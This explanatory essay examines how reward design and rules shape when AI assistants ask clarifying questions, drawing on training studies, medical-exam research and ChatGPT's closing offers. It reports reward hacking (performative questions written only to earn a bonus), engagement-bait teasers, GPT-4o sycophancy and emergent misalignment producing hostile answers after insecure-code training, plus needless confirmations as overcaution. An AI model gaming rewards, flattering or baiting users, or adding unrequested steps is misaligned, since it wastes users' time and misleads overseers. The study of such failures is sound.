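If a model gets a bonus for asking any question, a vague question is its best choice when there is only one Sam. Limiting the bonus to ambiguous requests fixes this, but when there are two Sams, a vague question still scores higher than acting immediately. Rewarding the model for the information it gains removes that advantage too, as long as the reward counts only information that matters.

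The first row already ranks every option correctly, so rewarding the result is enough in principle. But a model learns only from what it tries. If it never asks "Okafor or Reed?", training can't reinforce that question, even though it is worth 0.9.

### Rewarding when to ask and what to ask

CIGAsk, the training method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, adds two rewards to the result. One is for information, and measures how far the user's reply raises a frozen model's support for the correct answer. The other depends on whether annotators labelled the query ambiguous:

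| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| **Ambiguous query** | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Clear query** | −0.3 | 0 |

A second question earns no further bonus, but the reward values still favor asking. If the chance that a query is ambiguous is q, asking earns 0.6q − 0.3 on average and not asking earns −0.3q, so asking earns more once q exceeds one third. If not asking about a clear query also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one half.

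The developers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, first on about 1,300 example conversations and then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage the model attempted each query five times, and training made the better attempts more likely. GPT-4o played the user. The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, about 16% of them ambiguous. F1 here measures how far the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 1. These are the results for the 7B model on 1,952 queries:

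| Version | F1 | F1 after asking | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.312 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, must ask first | 0.177 | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, free to choose | 0.481 | 0.418 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the result | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
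| Result and information | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Result and ambiguity bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Rewarding only the result barely got the model to ask questions. After training on the example conversations, it never asked any in the test, so reinforcement learning probably had few successful questions to build on. The ambiguity bonus got it to ask more, but it also led to many more questions about clear queries, and adding the information reward did not bring that number back down. If 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, about 61% of the queries the full version asked about were clear.

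The information reward's contribution is harder to judge, because F1 after asking covers only the queries that each version chose to ask about. Removing this reward lowered F1 after asking from 0.768 to 0.700 in the 7B model. In the 3B model, F1 after asking fell from 0.633 to near zero (the paper gives no exact figure), although the model asked roughly as often as before.

That looks like the predicted failure, in which a model asks only to earn the bonus and gains nothing from the answer. But empty questions alone wouldn't produce a score near zero. A model that asks something useless and then answers as it would have anyway should score about the same as one that never asks, and the 3B model scored 0.543 before reinforcement learning, when it never asked. Something probably went wrong in its answers as well.

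Some of the failed questions were almost literally performative. Failed questions were about twice as common in the version without the ambiguity bonus. Most often, the model either wrote a question and supplied a plausible answer itself, or restated the query without asking anything. The first failure is like typing "Which Sam? Sam Reed" and continuing before the user can reply.

These figures all come from a single training run per version. When the developers changed the ambiguity bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, F1 dropped from 0.795 to about 0.70 in both cases. Either 0.3 is a very good choice or results vary a lot between runs. If they do vary that much, the variation could also explain the information reward's effect on overall F1 at 7B, which is smaller (0.051). The rise in asking from 17.1% to 87.3% is too large to dismiss in the same way.

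The results also depend on the user answering questions correctly. The developers replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a small model that often gave wrong replies. When asked "Which expense?", for example, it named research and development when the intended answer was selling and administrative costs. In a check of eight replies, only one matched what the user wanted. With this simulated user, CIGAsk asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous queries, and its F1 after asking was 0.536.

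Still, the method did not produce a model that asks about everything. CIGAsk asked for clarification on 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions in two sets of trivia and search questions it had not trained on. When the developers applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 9B, that model asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous PACIFIC queries and only 3.1% of clear ones. The formula therefore does not inevitably lead to the 26.0% seen with Qwen.

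### Why forced asking sometimes helps

Requiring the untrained Qwen model to ask nearly halved its score, but such a requirement doesn't always do harm. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) also used PACIFIC in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, where they made an untrained Gemma 2 9B ask one question before every answer. Its F1 score (out of 100) rose from 52.3 to 62.7 on ambiguous queries and fell from 71.5 to 68.9 on clear ones.

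On these figures, forced asking raises average accuracy only if more than about 20% of queries are ambiguous, before accounting for the user's time. Half the queries in this test were ambiguous, so forced asking raised average accuracy. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping assistant also earned more when it always had to ask one question than when it always answered immediately.

Applying the same figures to CIGAsk's 16% gives a predicted loss of less than one point in 100, far smaller than the drop from 0.312 to 0.177. Most of that drop must have another cause, such as poor questions or trouble using the replies. A vague question, for instance, gets no new facts from CIGAsk's simulated user.

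### When informative replies become the goal

InfoPO, Kong and colleagues' training method, rewards a question according to how much the user's reply changes the model's next action. This reward also has a loophole, because a broad question may draw a long reply that changes the action a great deal without supplying what the task needs.

InfoPO limits this with a gate, a weight on the information reward that depends on how the model's five attempts at a task turned out. If some attempts did better than others, the results show training what to favour. If all five failed, the results are no guide, and only the information reward can separate a failed attempt that asked a good question from one that didn't. This was common early in training. For Qwen2.5-7B, all attempts ended with the same result in 38% of groups on one set of tasks and 76% on simulated customer service. The gate is:

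gate = 1 / (1 + exp(s/T))

Here s is the standard deviation of the results and T is a constant. If every attempt has the same result, s is zero and the gate has its maximum value, 0.5. If T is 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the gate to 0.27. The reward for the result always counts in full.

To see what the gate prevents, Kong and colleagues trained another version with a fixed weight instead. They then examined the tenth of turns with the highest information reward:

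| | With the gate | With a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a specific missing detail, among the highest-rewarded turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic open questions, among the highest-rewarded turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average information reward for a specific question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average information reward for a generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Turns per episode | 10.4 | 13.5 |

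These figures describe only the highest-rewarded turns, so 31.2% is not the share of all the model's questions that were generic. Generic questions aren't necessarily needless, either. "How can I help you today?" counted as one, and it is a normal way to open a customer service conversation. The extra turns may also have included steps other than questions. The comparison had no matched set of clear requests, so we can't tell from it whether either version asked selectively.

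The effect on the work is clearer. A Qwen3-4B model trained with the gate averaged 0.481 over 13 measures, compared with 0.425 for one trained with a fixed weight. A model rewarded only for information averaged 0.319, slightly below its 0.326 before training.

In the table, generic questions scored higher in the version without the gate, even though both versions used the same formula for information. A likely reason is that the model being trained also calculates the score. If it learns to react strongly to whatever the user says, its questions score higher even when they find out little. CIGAsk's frozen model is meant to prevent this. When the model in training did the scoring instead, F1 after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.359, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries.

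Counting the details a question settles is a simpler substitute for measuring information, and it has a similar weakness. In *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to ask people what they want in a scientific diagram, and estimated how uncertain each feature was from 1,000 existing diagrams. If eight layouts are equally common, learning the layout gives 3 bits of information. If 99% of diagrams have a white background, learning the background colour gives 0.08 bits. A reward that counts settled features scores each of these as 1.

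The assistant trained on counts finished sooner, in 13.6 turns on average compared with 20.3, but it tended to ask broad questions of little consequence. Human judges preferred its diagrams in 28% of comparisons and those of the assistant trained on information in 68%. But bits measure how much diagrams vary, not what a particular user cares about, so a question about colours could earn a high reward even if the user would accept any of them.

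### Judging a reply by what comes next

Ordinary preference training, by contrast, can discourage useful questions. Raters typically see a conversation and two replies, and choose the better one. If one reply contains finished work and the other asks a question, they may prefer the finished work because the question won't help until the user answers it.

Suppose 70% of the people who type "Email Sam" mean Sam Reed and the other 30% mean Sam Okafor. Raters compare an assistant that emails Reed at once with one that asks "Okafor or Reed?" If each rater has one of the two in mind, those who mean Reed will probably prefer the finished email, and those who mean Okafor will probably prefer the question. Training on the majority's choice teaches the model to guess, even though, with the earlier payoffs, guessing is worth only 0.4 on average and asking is worth 0.9. The majority vote doesn't measure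 how badly a wrong guess serves the other 30%.

Raters, or a model standing in for them, can instead judge each reply by how the conversation turns out. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) do this by relabeling preference data using simulated future turns. CollabLLM (2025) likewise scores a reply by simulating the conversation that could follow it. In the example, the simulation would include the user's answer and the resulting email, so the question would get credit for the mistakes it prevents.

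But this works only if there is a penalty for asking. Without one, asking a question and then doing the work correctly never scores lower than doing it correctly at once, so asking "Shall I send it?" before sending an email scores the same as just sending it.

The reward also depends on how the simulated user replies. If the user answers "Could you tell me more?" with "Oh, I meant Reed," the vague question gets the same reward as the specific one. A preference label records only which reply was preferred, not by how much, so a question that prevents a disaster can count the same as one that saves a minor correction.

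### Checking questions against a list

Another approach is to write down in advance what a good question should find out. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, took complete exam-style questions and had a language model remove important details and list what was missing. For example, a question about a man with chest pain might lose his age, his medical history and the findings of his heart test. A judge model then checked which items on the list each of the assistant's questions asked about:

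| What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Asks about the whole list | 1 |
| Answers correctly on the last turn | 1 |
| Answers wrongly on the last turn | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

This penalises "Could you tell me more?" and any question about an irrelevant detail. But a long questionnaire could still pass, because the reward counts the listed items that a message covers and subtracts nothing for other questions. A message that asks about age, history, diet, travel and a dozen other things earns full marks if it covers every item on the list.

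The penalty is also larger for an early answer (−2) than for an empty question (−0.8). Answering at once was rarely right in training, since every question lacked something or contained a false claim. But the published formula makes no exception for an assistant that has already learned everything it needs.

Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. Prompting alone, by telling the model to ask first, raised it to 49.1%, as expected when every question is missing something. When the model already had every detail, it still asked at least one more question in 3.0% of cases after training, up from 0.3% before. A version trained to correct users' false claims asked such extra questions in 14.1% of cases, and in 46.3% on tasks involving such claims.

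In a separate set of tasks, the untrained model did all the clear ones without asking, while the trained model did 62.5% of them without asking. These rates suggest that there were only about eight clear tasks, so the drop may be three tasks. The drop is in the direction expected from the reward, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how often the model would ask needlessly in ordinary use.

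Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, put questions through four checks instead of one. Their model, CLARITI, reads an incomplete report of a software fault and asks all its questions at once, before a separate agent tries to fix the fault. Each check catches a different kind of empty question:

1. Redundancy: the report says that the program fails with exit code 1, and the model asks what the exit code is.
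2. Lack of variety: the model asks much the same question about every report, such as a stock request for version numbers.
3. Unanswerability: the model asks about the program's internal workings, which the person reporting the fault is unlikely to know.
4. Low relevance: the model asks about something that seldom affects whether the agent succeeds.

The reward for a set of questions is the average of the four scores, or zero if the set fails any check. The second check is unusual in targeting ritual questioning directly. It compares questions across different reports, because a stock question can look sensible in any single conversation.

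Given 250 incomplete reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the faults without asking anything. With the full reports, it fixed 41.6%. CLARITI's questions raised the rate to 36.8% and GPT-5's to 35.6%, a difference of only three faults. CLARITI's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 to GPT-5's 5.1.

Only 37% of CLARITI's questions asked for information that was missing from the shortened report and present in the full one. The true share of answerable questions could be higher, because people may know more than they wrote down.

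Without the answerability check in training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work. But removing the check lowered the share of answerable questions only from 37% to 34%. A version trained only on examples fixed just 24.2% of the faults, even though 38% of its questions were answerable. Something besides answerability must explain much of the difference in success.

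A question can pass all four checks and still be unnecessary. "What is the full error message?" is specific, answerable and usually relevant, but the agent might be able to get the message by running the program. The reward would not reflect this because it doesn't depend on whether the fault gets fixed. Measuring that would have required running the agent for every set of questions during training, which would have taken too much computing power.

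### Putting a price on questions

None of these checks makes the user's time an explicit cost. Berant and colleagues do this, and they let the price change from one conversation to the next:

reward = accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The assistant receives the penalties α and β before it responds, so a single model can learn to ask when the penalty for questions is low, cover several interpretations when the penalty for words is low, and guess when both are high. If a question raises expected accuracy by 10 points, it is worth asking at a penalty of 2 but not at 20.

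In training, the assistant had many conversations about each query, with a second model playing the user. For each pair of penalties, the researchers found the course of action with the highest average score across the query's possible readings, then trained the assistant on the best examples of it. Averaging matters because a lucky guess can get full marks under one reading.

The trained model asked less as the penalty per question rose, including at penalties it had not seen in training. Telling a model the penalty without training it was less reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% when each question deducted 20 points, although it should have asked less. The newer Gemini 3 Flash did ask less, dropping from 34% to 22%.

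This reward penalises any question that doesn't improve accuracy by more than the penalty for asking it, whatever the wording. It therefore discourages polished but pointless questions that a judge might approve. But a pointless question doesn't lower the reward when the penalty is zero, which was one of the three settings used in training. Averaged over all the penalty settings, the trained model asked a clarifying question on 42.9% of ambiguous PACIFIC queries and 20.6% of clear ones.

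Some of the questions about clear queries were mistakes by the model, but the reward seems to explain others. Berant and colleagues calculated in hindsight which course of action would have earned the highest reward, and that course included a question for 15.6% of the clear queries. Some of those cases may reflect chance differences between conversations. Others are probably ties, where asking carried no penalty and the answer made no difference.

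## Can a rule about asking turn into a ritual?

Rules about asking usually start with a sensible purpose, but they can produce ritualized questions, which recur in a fixed form or place whether or not anything is unclear. Suppose an assistant emails the wrong Sam, and its operator then tells it to ask a question before every email. The assistant can comply by asking "Is there anything else I should know?" each time, even when the user has given the recipient's full name.

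### Signs of a ritual

An evaluator who has many conversations with the same assistant can look for four signs:

1. Steady rate: the assistant asks about as often on clear requests as on ambiguous ones, so its selectivity is near zero.
2. Fixed position: the question always comes at the same point, such as the last sentence of a reply, wherever the difficulty arises.
3. Stock wording: the question would fit almost any request. To check this, an evaluator can shuffle the questions from 20 conversations and have a reader match each one to its request. "Okafor or Reed?" is easy to place, and "Could you tell me more?" is impossible.
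4. Unused answers: the assistant does the same thing whatever the user replies.

Each sign has innocent explanations. An agent may always ask its questions at the start because the user is about to go to bed. An assistant may use the same words, "Which Sam?", every time two Sams match because there is no better way to put it. A student pilot who asks "are you buckled up" before every flight shows the first three signs, but the question is still genuine because a "no" stops the take-off.

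A question can also be routine without showing the fourth sign. If an assistant asks about tone before every email and follows the answer, the steady rate of asking still shows that the question is routine.

### Taking the rule away

These signs show that a question has become routine, but not what keeps it going. To find that out, an evaluator can remove the rule and see which questions remain. This rule-removal test has three steps:

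1. Prepare matched pairs of clear and ambiguous requests, as for measuring selectivity.
2. Run each request many times with the instruction in the system prompt and many times without it.
3. Record how often the assistant asks, what it asks about, and where the question comes.

Each run should be a new conversation. Language models tend to continue patterns from earlier in a conversation, so an assistant that has ended five replies with a question may well end the sixth that way even after the instruction is removed. It also helps to replace the rule with an unrelated instruction in some runs, in case any change to the prompt alters the model's behavior.

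Suppose three assistants all ask a question every time while the rule is in force. Without it, they might behave like this:

| | Asks when there is one Sam | Asks when there are two Sams |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A** | 5% | 90% |
| **Assistant B** | 2% | 4% |
| **Assistant C** | 70% | 72% |

Assistant A recognises the ambiguity without help, so the rule mostly adds needless questions. Assistant B asks only because of the rule. Without it, B would guess between the two Sams, so its operator should hesitate before deleting the rule. A rule limited to duplicate names would be better than one that covers every email. Assistant C's habit doesn't depend on the rule, so rewriting the prompt may not stop it.

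The topic of the questions matters. If there are two Sams and B asks about tone rather than which Sam is meant, the rule doesn't even prevent the mistake that led the operator to write it.

Removing a reward is harder because it requires training a second copy of the model without that reward. CIGAsk did this with its bonus for asking about ambiguous queries. The bonus led to many needless questions, but it increased the rate of asking far more on ambiguous queries than on clear ones, so it would be wrong to call the result a ritual.

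A model can also keep asking questions after the instruction to ask them is removed, if its developers have since trained it to ask by default. If an evaluator deletes the instruction and the questions persist, the evaluator can't tell whether the developers intended them.

### Questions that earn marks in medical exams

Doctors are also trained and graded on the questions they ask. Bradford VTS's *CALGARY-CAMBRIDGE MODEL* sets out the model, a guide to conducting a consultation, as 71 points for trainee doctors. One point is to explore the patient's ideas about the cause of a problem, their concerns about it, and their expectations of the doctor. This matters because a patient with headaches may be terrified of a brain tumour, and a doctor who never asks could treat the pain without addressing the fear.

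An examiner can more easily tell whether a doctor asked a question than whether the doctor wanted to know the answer. The writer Leslie Jamison worked as an actor playing patients in medical exams, with a checklist that included "Voiced empathy for my situation/problem". *Assessing empathy in medical settings* recounts Jamison's observation that students "have to say the right words to get credit for compassion". That item rewards statements more than questions, but it works like a question quota because students can get credit just for saying the words.

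The best evidence about questions comes from the licensing exam for British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). In its Clinical Skills Assessment, candidates saw several actors playing patients while an examiner watched. *Performance features in clinical skills assessment* (Roberts, Atkins and Hawthorne, 2014) reported a large study of video recordings of this exam, and the same researchers published several more papers about it.

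In *Assessing health professionals' communication through role-play*, Atkins (2019) compared 50 of these exam consultations with 37 real ones from London surgeries. Of the ten most common phrases of three to five words in the exam, seven were versions of "tell me more about". Candidates used them mostly in the opening moments, and real GPs hardly used them at all. In one case, an actor says her sister's baby has cystic fibrosis and she wonders whether her own children would get it. The candidate, who passed, says sorry to hear that and then asks, "can you tell me a bit more about that".

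The phrase therefore has a usual position and stock wording, and it is common where an examiner is listening and rare elsewhere. Comparing the two sets of recordings is close to a rule-removal test, although both the doctors and the patients differed. Every exam patient was new to the candidate, whereas a GP may have known a real patient for years and could look up their records. Candidates had more to find out, which could explain some of the difference in how often the phrase was used. An open invitation is also often a sensible way to start when the doctor doesn't know how much the patient understands.

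Hawthorne, Roberts and Atkins (2017), in *Sociolinguistic factors affecting performance in the Clinical Skills Assessment of the MRCGP*, counted typical exam phrases in 40 cases, including statements such as "I'm sorry to hear about that" as well as questions. They also counted the misunderstandings and awkward moments that the actors raised:

| Result | Exam phrases per case | Misunderstandings and awkward moments per case |
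|---|---|---|
| **Clear fail** | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| **Borderline fail** | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| **Borderline pass** | 8.0 | 2.25 |
| **Clear pass** | 9.2 | 2.75 |

The best candidates used the most stock phrases, though the weaker of the two borderline groups used more than the stronger one. This surprised the researchers because examiners had complained about such phrases. One said of a candidate, "It seems just very formulaic and a lot of it seems learned."

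The explanation seems to be how candidates used the phrases. Weak candidates inserted them as isolated fragments and then often changed the subject to treatment. Strong candidates fitted them to the patient and the moment in the conversation. In the terms used for assistants, both groups had stock wording, but the weak candidates were more likely not to use the patient's answer.

In *Simulated consultations* (2016), Atkins, Roberts and colleagues interpret the strong candidates' skill less generously. These candidates also added small hesitations and everyday expressions and varied their intonation, which made learned phrases sound sincere. Atkins and colleagues conclude that the exam tests "the ability to voice a credible appearance of such communication". They also worry that the exam is unfair to doctors trained overseas, whose intonation may sound formulaic to a British examiner even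 when their questions are just as good.

The recordings don't show how much of the strong candidates' skill was acting, though they had fewer misunderstandings, which suggests that they were also listening. But the study shows how a grader who dislikes stock phrases can reward better disguised ones. The same could happen to an assistant trained to avoid repeating itself. "Is there anything else I should know about Friday's meeting?" would pass the matching test because a reader could easily link it to the right request, but it is pointless if the user has already said everything. A steady rate of asking is harder to hide, since an assistant can only lower its rate on clear requests by not asking there.

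Grading can also discourage good questions. In 7 of the 18 low-scoring cases, the candidate went back late in the consultation for information they had missed. Examiners called these consultations disorganised, and Hawthorne and colleagues found that late questions were associated with lower scores even when the candidate reached the right diagnosis and plan. A doctor who realises late that something is missing should still ask. An exam that marks this down encourages candidates to ask everything at the start, whether or not they need the answers yet.

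Police training has a similar example. Atkins cites Elizabeth Stokoe's finding that officers in role-played interviews often ask suspects for permission to use their first names. The officers' training materials recommend this as a way to build rapport, but it is much less noticeable in real interviews.

None of these studies followed candidates into practice, so they can't show whether a question learned for an exam becomes a lasting habit.

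### ChatGPT's closing offers

ChatGPT often ends a reply by offering to do something else, as in "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" Most of these questions aren't meant to clarify the request, but they show what a ritual looks like in a widely used assistant.

The habit is older than the complaints of 2025 and 2026. In March 2023, a user called ytu8 reported in *Could you make ChatGPT stop asking the user to ask questions?* that they couldn't stop ChatGPT from ending every response by inviting another question. Google's models have done the same. In *Model keeps asking "Is there anything else I can help you with?"*, Hernando described that question at the end of almost every reply, in both voice and vision mode. A member of the forum's staff passed the complaint on.

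*Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, written by a daily user, compares these endings to "scaffolding left up after the structure is built". In *Disabling Follow-Up Questions never worked for as long as I had ChatGPT*, another user reports that ChatGPT still asked whether to write the next chapter of a story, even though follow-up questions had been switched off in the settings for a year. The user may have misunderstood the setting, which could control suggestions that the app displays separately and have no effect on what the model writes. If so, this case doesn't show that the questions persist after a rule is removed.

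By March 2026 some of the offers had turned into teasers. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion on 7 March in which users shared examples. One user had asked about a wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s hairstyle, and the reply ended by mentioning a "very specific mistake" stylists make, without saying what it was. A teaser is worse than a routine offer because it withholds something the answer could have included.

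OpenAI responded quickly with an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the update improved the tone of follow-ups and reduced teaser-style phrasing, including "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The note confirms that the model wrote such endings often enough for OpenAI to act, but it gives no figures and describes only a change in phrasing. ChatGPT could stop writing "If you want…" and still end just as many replies with an offer. To check, someone would have to give both versions the same requests and count the replies that end with an offer.

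Forum posts can't show how common the endings were either, because people who like them or don't notice them have little reason to post. The posts do show that users of different products, years apart, describe the same kind of question in the same place.

None of these posts contains evidence about how OpenAI trained the model, and the release note doesn't give a reason for the endings. Many users still believe they know the cause. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT* assumes that the endings are there to encourage engagement and to help inexperienced users. It is reasonable to suspect the first motive, since a company that sells subscriptions benefits when people keep chatting.

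Other explanations are at least as plausible. Human raters may prefer replies that end with an offer because they seem attentive. Models may also have learned the habit from training text that includes customer service conversations, which often end this way. The small Qwen model in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's simulated shop constantly made such offers, even though it is free and people can run it on their own computers. This weakens the link with subscriptions only a little, because the researchers had told the model to act as a shopping assistant, and shop assistants make offers.

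A company could also produce the habit unintentionally. If training rewards replies that users respond to, endings that invite a response will become more common. Something similar happened with flattery in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI connected the problem with changes meant to make better use of user feedback. The case shows that a model can acquire a habit its developer has publicly rejected, but it doesn't explain the closing offers.

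Records of what OpenAI rewarded would settle the question. It could also help to train two copies of a model on the same conversations, reward only one of them for how long users stay, and compare how often each ends a reply with an offer.

### What developers' rules say about asking

An early draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, treated clarifying questions partly as a matter of style, like formatting or chattiness. The copy in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec* describes a planned setting called "interactive". With the setting on, as it was by default, the assistant would use "a chatty style with clarifying questions". With it off, the assistant would include only what the request called for, which is useful when the output goes to a program that can't answer questions. But an assistant could satisfy the description of the default style by asking a question about anything.

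The 2025 Model Spec gives a better reason to ask, since it has the assistant weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents. An agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs, and should prefer reversible steps. These principles can justify asking for permission even when the request is clear. An update of 18 August 2026 clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asks for the notes from Friday's meeting and there was no meeting on Friday, the assistant should say so instead of asking "Which notes?"

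Anthropic's published system prompts are stricter, and have the model ask at the outset only when it must, or attempt an answer first. None of these rules sets a quota for questions, but they affect where questions appear. A model that answers first will put its clarifying questions at the end of the reply, where routine offers also go. "This assumes you meant the 2016 film. Did you mean the 1967 one?" and "Would you like a list of other Disney films?" would both come at the end, so an evaluator has to rely on the other signs to tell them apart.

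Rules can also limit repetition. Microsoft's design guidance *Pattern 10A* warns that clarifying questions interrupt the user and recommends using them cautiously. It also advises designers to avoid endless loops of further questions when one fails to clear things up.

Anthropic's broader approach is to rely less on rules. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company contrasts applying broad principles with "mechanically following specific rules". In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour it wants from its models, Anthropic hopes that Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to "construct any rules we might come up with itself". An assistant with that understanding wouldn't need a rule about when to ask.

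Principles can become rituals too. Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. If the model that ranks them tends to treat questions as a sign of care, it will favour replies with questions even though no rule requires them. An evaluator should therefore run the same tests on an assistant that has principles but no rules.

### Does a narrow rule teach a broader self-image?

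Anthropic's argument against rigid rules goes beyond needless questions, because it believes that training Claude on even a narrow behaviour often changes the model's wider understanding of who it is. The constitution's example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this isn't in the person's interest. Claude might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about helping the person, and that trait could then appear in situations the rule doesn't cover.

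A rule about asking could have the same effect. Suppose developers train a model to ask for confirmation before every step, even steps the user has plainly requested and can easily undo. These questions don't help the user, so the pattern fits a broader tendency to shift blame onto others. If the model learns that tendency, it might also add needless warnings, avoid giving definite opinions, and point out that the user approved whatever went wrong.

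But the model could also draw less worrying conclusions from the same training. It might learn to ask only before steps in that kind of task. It might learn that this operator is cautious, or that good assistants follow house rules. Anthropic objects mainly to unexplained rules, and giving a reason may change which conclusion the model draws. For example, "Confirm before deleting, because nobody can restore these files" presents the question as a way to protect the user.

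*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea that the effects of narrow training can spread. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterward, about 20% of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

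In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not become broadly harmful, so the code alone can't explain the change. What the code implied about the assistant seems to have mattered, much as Anthropic's argument would predict.

That result may not extend to clarifying questions, which the experiment didn't involve. Asking an unnecessary question is a minor nuisance compared with the betrayal of secretly giving someone dangerous code, and a model might draw no conclusion about its character from it. The experiments that did reward questions measured how often models asked and how well they did their tasks, but not wider changes in character. CIGAsk's model seldom asked when it was given unfamiliar kinds of questions, so even the habit of asking didn't spread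 very far. It is not known whether a rule about asking can change a model's self-image.

Researchers could run a fairly simple test of this directly by training three copies of a model on the same email tasks. The first would ask a question before every email, the second would do the same but with training examples that explain why, and the third would ask only when two contacts match. All three would then do unrelated work, such as reviewing an essay or admitting to a mistake in a calculation, and people who don't know which copy is which would rate how defensive each one is. If Anthropic's argument holds for questions, the first copy should be the most defensive. The test should include enough examples that all three copies ask the same total number of questions, because otherwise the amount of asking could explain the result.

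### Where a fixed rule is worth having

In a passage of the constitution quoted in *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, Anthropic also concedes that judgement adapts better to new situations but with some loss of "predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

Predictability matters to people who have to plan around an assistant. If staff know that their assistant always confirms before sending anything outside the company, they can delegate work without wondering whether it will consider a particular email important enough to check. An assistant that decides case by case may ask fewer questions and make fewer mistakes overall, but people can't predict when it will ask.

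A fixed rule is also much easier to check. Suppose an agent permanently deletes files 1,000 times in a month, and the rule is to confirm first. An auditor can search the log for deletions with no confirmation before them, and each one is a violation. If the instruction was to confirm "when appropriate", someone would have to judge all 1,000 cases, and two careful people would disagree about some of them. Publishing the rule lets outsiders check it too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls for a clear public framework for how AI systems should behave. A framework doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, as the flattery in GPT-4o showed, but people could point to the gap between the model's behavior and OpenAI's guidance because OpenAI had written down that it discouraged flattery.

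The case for a rule about asking is strongest for actions that can't be undone. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested were barely more cautious before changing something than before writing a report. If a model's judgement is that unreliable, requiring it to stop and ask before any deletion or cancellation would prevent some serious mistakes.

A rule that requires confirmation only works while people read the confirmations. A user who has approved 300 deletions in a row may approve the next one without looking, and then the user's approval has become a ritual. An operator can test for this in a practice environment by occasionally having the assistant ask "Delete all 4,000?" when the user asked to delete 40 files. If most people click yes, the question no longer protects them, and a rule that covers fewer actions would probably work better.

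The wording of a rule can also make a ritual less likely. An assistant can satisfy "Ask a question before every email" with an empty question. "If the contact search returns more than one match, name the matches and ask which one the user means" ties the question to something that is actually unclear, and it is just as easy to audit because the log contains both the search results and the question. But it covers only the ambiguity its author thought of. It won't help if the search returns one Sam and the user meant a different Sam who isn't in the address book, so the assistant still needs some judgement about when to ask.
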